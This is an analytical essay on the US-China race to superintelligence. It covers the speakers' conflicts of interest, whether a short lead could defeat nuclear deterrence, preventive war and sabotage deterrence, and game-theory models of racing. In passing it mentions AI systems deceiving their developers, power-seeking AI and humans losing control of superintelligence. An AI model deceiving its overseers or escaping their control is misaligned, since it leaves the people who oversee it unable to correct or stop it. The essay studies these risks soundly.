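Nvidia has a reason to play down a race to superintelligence. If building superintelligence first would settle the contest between the two countries, and access to chips determines who builds it first, Washington should block all sales of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia would lose that business. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Oracle, which sells cloud computing, and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have also objected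 to the controls. Nvidia does want America to win a race over whose hardware the world uses, in which each chip sold to China counts as a success. In the United States, it has cited the American lead as a reason for caution about regulation, as Dally did in the Senate.

Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that Nvidia's chief executive faces a dilemma. If Chinese chips are as good as Nvidia's, the export controls are not costing Nvidia a huge market; if Nvidia's are better, selling them to China will speed up Chinese AI. However, Chinese chips could be worse than Nvidia's but good enough for most customers, in which case the controls would still cost Nvidia sales. The second half of the dilemma still holds, because Chinese developers want Nvidia's chips to train better models.

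The Chinese government can weaken the case for export controls by persuading Washington that they are unnecessary because China has no dangerous ambitions, or that they are useless because China can make its own chips. It has apparently tried the second argument. According to Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda*, China acted before trade talks as though it no longer needed Nvidia's chips, while asking Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips that China could not make in quantity. The research firm SemiAnalysis suspected that China was bluffing to obtain a more powerful chip. Beijing's modesty about superintelligence could also weaken the case for controls, which is a good reason to distrust what Chinese diplomats say about it abroad. It is less of a reason to distrust the plans that Beijing writes for its own officials.

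Campaigners who want to slow AI down hear China raised as an objection more often than any other, so they gain if the public stops believing in the race. Alex Amadori and Andrea Miotti, two of the four people who wrote the study that quotes *The Most Dangerous Fiction* at length, work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. These groups also have money. The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 organised a call for a six-month pause, once received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. Scholars such as Ó hÉigeartaigh, who have criticised the race for years, also have reputations to protect.

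The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded people on several sides of the debate, which suggests that it was not trying to buy a single conclusion about China. It paid for work at RAND and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both helped to shape the Biden administration's approach to China, and a former researcher from the Georgetown centre was among those behind the chip controls. The foundation had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and it is now the main funder of Transformer, according to Liu's article on the race.

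The critics disagree about policy too. Hashim, who edits Transformer and co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, wants Washington to keep slowing Chinese AI while working towards an agreement with Beijing. In *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, Hashim supports stricter enforcement of the chip controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models. So a critic can think the race claim is false and still want to preserve the American lead.

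Either side can easily accuse the other of bad motives. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international regulation, the head of the American Edge Project said that American lawmakers were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. A hostile reader could similarly dismiss Abiri for teaching at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. These associations have no bearing on whether a lead in AI would last.

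### Weighing an interested speaker

Probability theory gives a precise account of what an interest does to a speaker's word. A listener who hears somebody assert a claim should multiply the odds that it is true by

P(the speaker says it, if it is true) / P(the speaker says it, if it is false)

Suppose that a company seeking subsidies would warn of a Chinese race 95 per cent of the time if there were one, and 90 per cent of the time if there were not. The ratio is about 1.06, so a listener who began at 50 per cent should move to 51. Now suppose that an analyst with nothing to gain would give the same warning 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false. The ratio is 4, and the listener should move to 80 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

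The company has an interest in the race claim, so its warning is very weak evidence for or against a race. The same is true of a Chinese diplomat's denial. But an interest is no reason to discount evidence that others can check. When Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of copying its models, for example, the number of fraudulent accounts matters more than Anthropic's motives.

Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry to past groups that exaggerated foreign threats, had privileged information and gained from competitive policies. AI executives have privileged information, but most of it concerns their own models. They know better than outsiders how much of their research AI already does, and so whether an intelligence explosion might be near. They have no special insight into what Xi Jinping wants. Their claims about how decisive a lead might be should therefore carry more weight than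 their claims about whether China is trying to get one.

Many people who make the race claim believe it and also gain from it. People tend to believe what benefits them, but those who already think that AGI is near and will decide the balance of power are also more likely to found AI companies or invest in them. Aschenbrenner published his essay before he started his fund, so the fund may show only that he was willing to bet on his own forecast. Even then, the bet is on rapid growth in AI and would pay off whether or not China was racing.

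Willingness to lose money for a belief is a better sign of sincerity. Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. His support for chip controls is weaker evidence, because the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. OpenAI's list of requests in 2025 contained little that would have cost it money. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI had also threatened to move its business elsewhere if the American government did not support it enough. That threat is hard to reconcile with a belief that the free world's future depends on America winning the race.

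Consistency over time is also evidence that someone believes the claim, although people can change their position because the facts changed as well as because their interests did. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government, and two years later he warned senators about Chinese competitors. In between, China had published its AI plan and Facebook had failed to get into the Chinese market. Helberg has been more consistent. He published a book about technological conflict with China in 2021, long before the commission's report, so he probably believed what he told Reuters, even though he had not shown it to be true.

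People mostly interpret new evidence about the race as support for the policies they already want. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks said it proved Trump right to remove Biden's rules on AI, while Amodei argued that it made chip controls more important. Wang's motives are less clear. Weeks after his advertisement about winning the "AI War", he published a strategy paper with Eric Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, in which they warned that a race to superintelligence could become "global Russian roulette". If he had only been selling, he would have had little reason to sign that warning. He may have thought that the race was real, that America had to win it, and that it might kill everyone.

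The clearest evidence of sincere belief in the race comes from people who no longer stood to gain from claiming it. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, senior Biden officials privately told Axios reporters that they had calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting there first. They had seen intelligence that outsiders have not, which gives their view some weight. But they described their own determination to stay ahead, and did not say they had found a Chinese programme to build AGI or superintelligence.

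## Strategic analysis: would being first be decisive, and could the contest cause a war?

American officials often justify racing by describing what would happen if they lost. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter and there would be "no day after tomorrow", according to ChinaTechNews's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). In April he had put the American lead at three to six months, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). Both claims could be true only if a lead of a few months in AI can give one country overwhelming power over another that has nuclear weapons.

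### From a lead of months to domination

The argument that it can has four steps:

1. AI takes over AI research, and an intelligence explosion begins in the leading country.
2. The explosion turns a lead of months into a technological gap that would normally take decades to open.
3. The leader turns that gap into weapons or cyberattacks that its rival cannot resist.
4. These defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival can no longer threaten retaliation and has to obey.

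Nick Bostrom's version depends mainly on the first two steps. In *Superintelligence* he argued that a very fast takeoff would probably leave one project far ahead of the others, while a slow one would leave several close together. Leopold Aschenbrenner's version extends to military power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his forecast of a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", whose owners would "wield complete dominance" over everyone else. A superintelligence might, for example, find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or design an impenetrable missile defence. In Bessent's version, as Matt Sheehan paraphrased it to Thompson, a Chinese superintelligence could demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities.

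How decisive a lead would be depends largely on how fast AI accelerates research. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. Five years could matter a lot in a conventional war, but the United States is much further ahead of North Korea than that and still cannot safely disarm it. For a six-month lead to equal fifty years of ordinary progress, research would have to run a hundred times faster than normal.

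### Small leads, stolen models and slow factories

The second step fails if AI improves gradually and the follower keeps up. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore have to get many levels ahead, but each new level may be harder to reach, and rivals may learn from the leader's models.

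The follower can also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security, on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. AI companies generally rank at level two or three and are unlikely to reach four or five within months. Soviet spies got key information even from the Manhattan Project. China would still need chips to run and improve a stolen model, and it has far fewer than the United States, so theft might narrow the gap without closing it.

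The third step takes time even if the second succeeds. James Fearon, a political scientist, points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until somebody builds the factories, and that an army then has to learn how to use the drones. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Pentagon can take more than a year to certify a model for secret work. He cites reports that American officers planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. He concludes that an American lead could disappear within weeks or months unless Washington used an untested superintelligence in an all-out first strike.

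Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need no factories. Fearon concedes that if one side's AI could find every weakness in the other's military networks and fix every weakness in its own, that side might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while. He does not know whether this is realistic. Graylin expects any such advantage to be brief, and notes that a commercially available model soon matched the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with restricted access.

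### Can a superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

Even a large military lead would not be decisive if the weaker country could still destroy the stronger one's cities. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon thinks its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

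To escape this, a country would need either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it had to hit 300 targets, including submarines, launchers, bombers and bunkers, and had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances were independent, it would destroy all of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Even at 99.9 per cent per target, at least one would survive about a quarter of the time. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, so it could not be sure of these probabilities.

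The defender can make its weapons harder to target by building decoys, moving the weapons at random or hiding them in new places. Fearon reports a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, America could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put its own in Lake Baikal. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly, it seems, because it worries about American missile defences.

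The calculation above assumes that targets fail one at a time, but a cyberattack on the command system might disable them all at once. Fearon proposes isolating that system more strictly from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed code tables. The effects of an attack on communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

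Fearon admits that none of this would stop a superintelligence that could brainwash a country's generals. But anyone who assumes it could do anything physics allows can't consistently recommend racing, because no government could then trust its own leaders with it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to rule out a decisive advantage, but it gives no reason to expect one. Deterrence can also survive a good deal of uncertainty, because an attacker has to be almost certain of destroying all of the defender's nuclear weapons before it can safely strike.

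Opinions differ widely on whether being first would be decisive. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A reader who had also investigated the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, because almost none of the proposed weapons would reliably prevent retaliation. The nuclear specialists Sheehan has talked to seem to hold views closer to the reader's. Their scepticism is well founded as long as defenders have time to adapt, but nobody knows whether they would in a very fast intelligence explosion.

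A lead could also matter without being decisive. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That danger is a reason for America to protect its bases and missiles, but it is much smaller than the danger of permanent subjection.

### The case for an American lead

The best arguments for staying ahead don't require America to dominate anyone. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that America could use part of its lead during the intelligence explosion to work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. A country with a rival close behind would find it harder to pause development for that work.

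Aschenbrenner also expected America to use its strength to establish an international safety regime. In May 2026 Bessent said that China was interested in discussing AI guardrails because America was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In testimony to the House of Representatives, Mark Beall (2025) proposed that America outcompete China commercially and militarily but remain open to a narrow, verified deal on superintelligence, because the race to build it "cannot be won – only survived".

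Supporters of racing also fear that a Chinese superintelligence would make authoritarian rule permanent. They argue that slowing development of the most advanced AI would slow safety research, because researchers need capable models to study and, increasingly, to help with the work.

Pausing development to work on safety would use up America's lead, which weakens the safety argument. If Bessent's estimate is right, America could pause for at most three to six months before China caught up. Its government would also have to want to pause, and Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

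*Against racing to AGI* adds that racing reduces the time for safety work at every stage. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more capable one arrives. Much safety research also assumes that somebody can stop when a problem is found. For example, a test that catches a model deceiving its developers is little use if the company feels unable to hold the model back.

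Technical research would do little about some of the other catastrophes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. A small group might misuse an obedient AGI to seize power. Repeated shocks might break down the systems that societies depend on, or humans might lose control gradually, without any single AI rebelling. Preventing these catastrophes takes laws, treaties and public debate, which are all slow.

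These objections apply more to hurrying than to having a lead. America could protect its lead without developing AI any faster, by guarding its models against theft and enforcing its chip controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether America should race if China were certain to race regardless. They consider this scenario unrealistic because American restraint would make China less likely to race.

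Bargaining from strength may persuade a rival to negotiate when the lead is small, but a rival that expects the lead to become overwhelming has reason to fear that any agreement will later be worthless. As Rendall and colleagues point out, Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume that America could reach superintelligence without China attacking first. America would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

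### Would a Chinese victory be much worse?

How much risk America should accept to win depends on how bad losing would be. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control will build it, because that is the smaller risk.

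The answer can change if the two outcomes are not equally bad. Suppose China would keep control of its superintelligence, and Chinese domination would be less than half as bad as human extinction. Holding back would then cause less expected harm than building, so the same government should wait. The example also leaves out war and treats China's behaviour as independent of America's.

There are good reasons to fear Chinese domination. A one-party state with unchallengeable power could abolish elections abroad as well as at home, and a superintelligence that detected every plot might keep it in power indefinitely. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, goes too far in saying that China views AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop", because much of China's AI policy concerns factories and public services. But a state that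 already censors its citizens would probably use superintelligence to control them more closely.

Katzke and Futerman agree that American domination would be better than Chinese domination if the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. A company head, president or security agency in control of a superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Racing would increase the danger, because the builders would work quickly and secretly, with little public oversight. The danger of a coup reduces the difference between an American and a Chinese victory but does not remove it. Elections, independent courts and a free press give Americans more chances to stop someone from seizing power, at least before the superintelligence is finished.

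If nobody could control a superintelligence, which country built it would matter much less than which government was more likely to stop development in time. The Communist Party's fear of rivals gives it a reason to be careful, though officials in a system that punishes bad news might hide the first signs of trouble. American researchers can warn the public more easily, but the government does not have to act on their warnings. A Chinese victory would therefore be much worse than an American one mainly if superintelligence could be controlled and gave the winner a decisive advantage.

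### Three dangers, including war

Rendall and colleagues warn that a country considering a race faces three dangers: a rival may overtake it, the contest may cause a war, and humans may lose control of AI. On the first, at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. If American racing provokes China into a national effort it would not otherwise have made, the United States will have created a more dangerous competitor.

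Loss of control is the only one of the three dangers that was absent from earlier arms races. AGI is faster and easier to build without much attention to safety, so the least careful competitor may finish first and decide the outcome for everyone. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

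This danger also weakens the case for a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that an intelligence explosion fast enough that a small lead could be decisive would also leave engineers the least time to develop new methods of control. An AI that could defeat the Chinese army could also defeat the American one, so no country would win if its makers lost control of it.

The contest could cause a war in several ways. Armies might hand more decisions to machines, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Countries can use satellites to count a rival's missiles but not to judge how capable its AI models are, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. The most direct route is preventive war, in which a country attacks because it expects to be much weaker later.

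Delaney explains preventive war with a theory that Fearon published in 1995. War is wasteful, so two rational states should normally prefer a bargain. If one has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the other could give it about 80 per cent of what they are disputing, and both would avoid the damage of a war. But a bargain works only if both sides will keep it, and a country with a decisive advantage could break any promise without being punished. Its rival therefore has a reason to fight while it still can, even if the leading country's intentions are peaceful.

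The race claim therefore contains a contradiction, or at least a trap. The more decisive superintelligence would be, the more reason America has to build it first, and the more reason China has to stop America from doing so. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways in which America could race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no need to hurry. America might hide its project, but the data centres, power supply and movements of researchers would be hard to conceal. China might think it could still win, but that requires a close race, which would leave America no time to spare for safety.

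Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and America gains little by racing. If China cannot, it has a stronger reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who hold the race claim in its full form, because it accepts their assumptions. It is weaker against someone who wants an ordinary technological lead over China, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a separate policy. Karl Mueller argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that the danger of war also depends on what leaders believe. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike would not work, a government that wrongly feared one might attack to prevent it. American officials give Beijing a reason for that fear when they say publicly that the winner of the AI race will dominate everyone else.

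There are also reasons to doubt that China would attack. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction until very late. One of Delaney's readers expects it to look like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that develop too gradually to cause alarm. Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would be very dangerous and might not destroy the programme. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless research. But they add that America risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in its rival's laboratories. Taiwan increases the risk of war, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

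Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, according to the editors' summary of her chapter in the same collection. The most dangerous time, in her view, is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. But openness would be hard to maintain, because countries that think the winner will take everything have good reason to keep their progress secret, even in a faster race.

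### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think this fear of attack could prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, starting with covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, and bombing data centres only as a last resort. If every country expected this, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

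One advantage of the plan over racing is that a country does not have to build a superintelligence to stop its rival from having one. *Against racing to AGI* describes the plan as worth studying, particularly if a catastrophe or a decisive advantage seemed imminent, because even a temporary halt would give people time to improve safety methods and negotiate.

Three RAND researchers doubt that the threat is credible. One of them summarises their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which an attack would become necessary. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but an AI model might become dangerous over several months without anyone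 outside the laboratory noticing.

Other critics share these doubts. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, has written about the changes the plan would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney can doubt the plan and still fear war, because a threat that fails to deter can still lead to fighting.

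Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the arrangement would in any case be temporary. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers build powerful models without huge data centres, so saboteurs would have less to target. AI might also become good enough at finding and repairing security flaws to defeat most cyberattacks. A country could then carry out its threat only with missiles. Both governments would also have to understand the threat in the same way, which would be difficult when they do not yet agree that superintelligence is possible or decisive.

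Covert sabotage is more plausible than air strikes. It costs less, the attacker can deny it, and a government that thought it was losing might try it to gain a few months. But secrecy makes it a poor deterrent, because a country can't be deterred by an attack it never notices. Sabotage could also cause a war by accident. When a training run fails, engineers may be unable to tell whether an enemy or their own mistake caused it, and a frightened government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

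## Formal models: when racing raises the risk of catastrophe

Whether a government should race depends on how much it would gain by winning, how much danger haste adds and what it expects its rival to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, lets researchers vary one of these factors while holding the others fixed. They can then work out which beliefs and payoffs would make racing sensible for a self-interested government, and how dangerous the race would be. They cannot use a model to find out what Beijing or Washington wants.

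Researchers use most of these models to find an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be disastrous for everybody.

### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI works, and 1 − *s* is the probability that it causes a disaster.

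A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *h* if a rival's AI succeeds. Hostility, *h*, runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). The higher the maximum capability, μ, the more capability matters compared with corner-cutting. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, which is a lot if capabilities differ by at most half a point, but little if they can differ by ten.

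The pressure to cut safety is easiest to see when the teams know each other's capabilities. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the level of hostility. The runner-up gives up only if losing is worth at least as much as winning, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below Δ/*h*. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum hostility, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If hostility falls by half, the risk falls to 40 per cent.

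The equilibrium formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *h* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *h* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *h* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater hostility between teams either raises the chance of disaster or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually does the same, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*hn*), or zero if μ is larger than *hn*, so doubling the number of teams has the same effect as doubling the hostility. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer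 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts them towards speed.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, two strong teams will also be reckless whenever they are close in capability. Making capabilities public can still be safer than having each team know only its own, when hostility between teams is low and capability matters little. In this model, a headline that Chinese AI has nearly caught up is therefore dangerous even if it is true.

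In this model, a team's hostility depends on both how much it wants to beat its rivals and how bad it thinks a disaster would be. A team that thinks a disaster would be far worse than a rival's victory has a hostility close to 0, even if it strongly prefers to win, and so has more reason to be careful. The model excludes teams with a hostility above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

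### When openness helps

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modelled two states, each with a performance *k* equal to its capability minus its safety, and gave the first state this chance of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−m(k₁ − k₂))

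The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if it is 10 and 99 per cent if it is 50. (Decisiveness here means how reliably a small lead wins the race. Whether the winner can then dominate the loser is a matter of hostility in this model, because a state that stands to lose its security will mind losing more.)

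The risk of disaster usually rises with *m*, because when *m* is low, cutting corners barely changes a state's odds of winning. Luck also changes how information affects the risk. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if those capabilities are far apart, but drop their precautions if they are close. In the main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below.

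Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness grows as a technology matures and engineers learn which steps are needed to build it. If so, the United States and China would benefit from being open about their capabilities early on, but revealing that they are nearly level might raise the risk of catastrophe if they do it shortly before one of them reaches superintelligence. Nobody has measured *m* for superintelligence. Governments' beliefs about *m* also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could persuade states to take risks for an advantage they would not get.

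They also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, because a careless rival could still cause a disaster, and so both take fewer. This version fits AI better than the simpler one, because a Chinese laboratory six months behind an American one could still lose control of a dangerous model.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

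In those models, everyone is already racing, and the question is how carefully. The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma are about the earlier choice of whether to race. In this table, 4 is the best outcome for a country and 1 is the worst.

| Outcome for a country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
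| It holds back and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in how each side ranks its top two outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to race. A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, has a second equilibrium in which both hold back. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each side expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman see superintelligence as a trust dilemma.

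A 2026 post on LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates the level of risk at which the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a country building superintelligence alone loses *D* if it loses control of it, which has probability *p*, and otherwise gains *W*. If neither country builds it, both get 0. Building alone is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is more than 0 only if *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The prisoner's dilemma therefore ends at a risk of 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

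This formula leaves out the damage a country would suffer by losing the race to a foreign power, because that damage is a reason to race only if its rival is racing. One reader raised the better objection that an ageing leader may value winning enormously if they hope superintelligence will let them live almost forever.

### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives both games from the same payoffs. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Each chooses either to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and give less attention to risk. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, each loses *c*, which accounts for misuse, loss of control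 and instability between great powers.

Accelerating always raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to it. If its rival is keeping to the baseline pace, accelerating also makes the country lose *c*, but if the rival is already accelerating, both countries lose *c* anyway. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. With *A* at 1, *B* at 0 and *x* at 0.1, the game changes from one to the other when *c* is 0.4.

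A country in this model should still accelerate if it expects its rival to, however large *c* becomes. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases a much gloomier argument on this. When a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, the harm cancels out of each side's decision about when to deploy. A bigger catastrophe therefore deters neither side, and only means that more of the deployments carry an expected loss. Tan calls the conditions under which rational players deploy despite that expected loss the "suicide region", and expects that even serious accidents would not stop them.

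Tan contrasts this with the RAND result, in which a large enough danger makes cooperation stable. But the two models give the same result for a country whose rival is already accelerating. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, while Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose before the race begins. Which model applies therefore depends on whether China and the United States are already racing to AGI. Two of Tan's remedies would change the payoffs even during a race: making developers face a liability large enough to outweigh the prize, or having winners commit to sharing the prize. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so the liability would have to take effect beforehand.

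RAND's researchers also let the countries choose repeatedly whether to accelerate, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Until it does, each country earns ordinary returns from better AI. Suppose accelerating would gain a country 0.1 more than it risked when AGI arrived. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent per round, both countries will stick to the baseline pace as long as it yields about 0.011 more per round than accelerating alone. At 50 per cent, the baseline pace has to yield 0.1 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats can help, but AGI may arrive and end the game before anyone can carry out the threat.

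### Four outcomes for a moratorium

In RAND's model, a country gains no safety by holding back alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the paper's algebra for themselves.

Each of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, either races or pauses. Four quantities determine which is better:

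- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth. At zero the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. At *C* = 5 it is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, blurs the effect of a lead. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

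In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses takes every precaution, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. A state that races moves faster, but its victory ends in catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Those surveys measure how dangerous researchers think advanced AI is, not how much danger a race adds. The model also favours pausing by assuming that a pause removes all the risk.

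Four kinds of outcome are possible:

| Outcome | Who pauses | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both | Catastrophe would be so costly that neither gains by racing |
| Preemption | Neither | Each fears its rival's victory more than catastrophe |
| Trust | Both or neither | Each will pause only if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | Only the frontrunner | The frontrunner can afford to be careful, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake |

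The formulas in the paper's appendix give these boundaries for two evenly matched states. The outcome is Preemption below the lower boundary, Trust between the two, and Safe Harmony above the upper one.

| Settings | Lower boundary | Upper boundary |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* ≈ 1.6 | *C* ≈ 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* ≈ 0.8 | *C* ≈ 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* ≈ 0.8 | *C* ≈ 5.9 |

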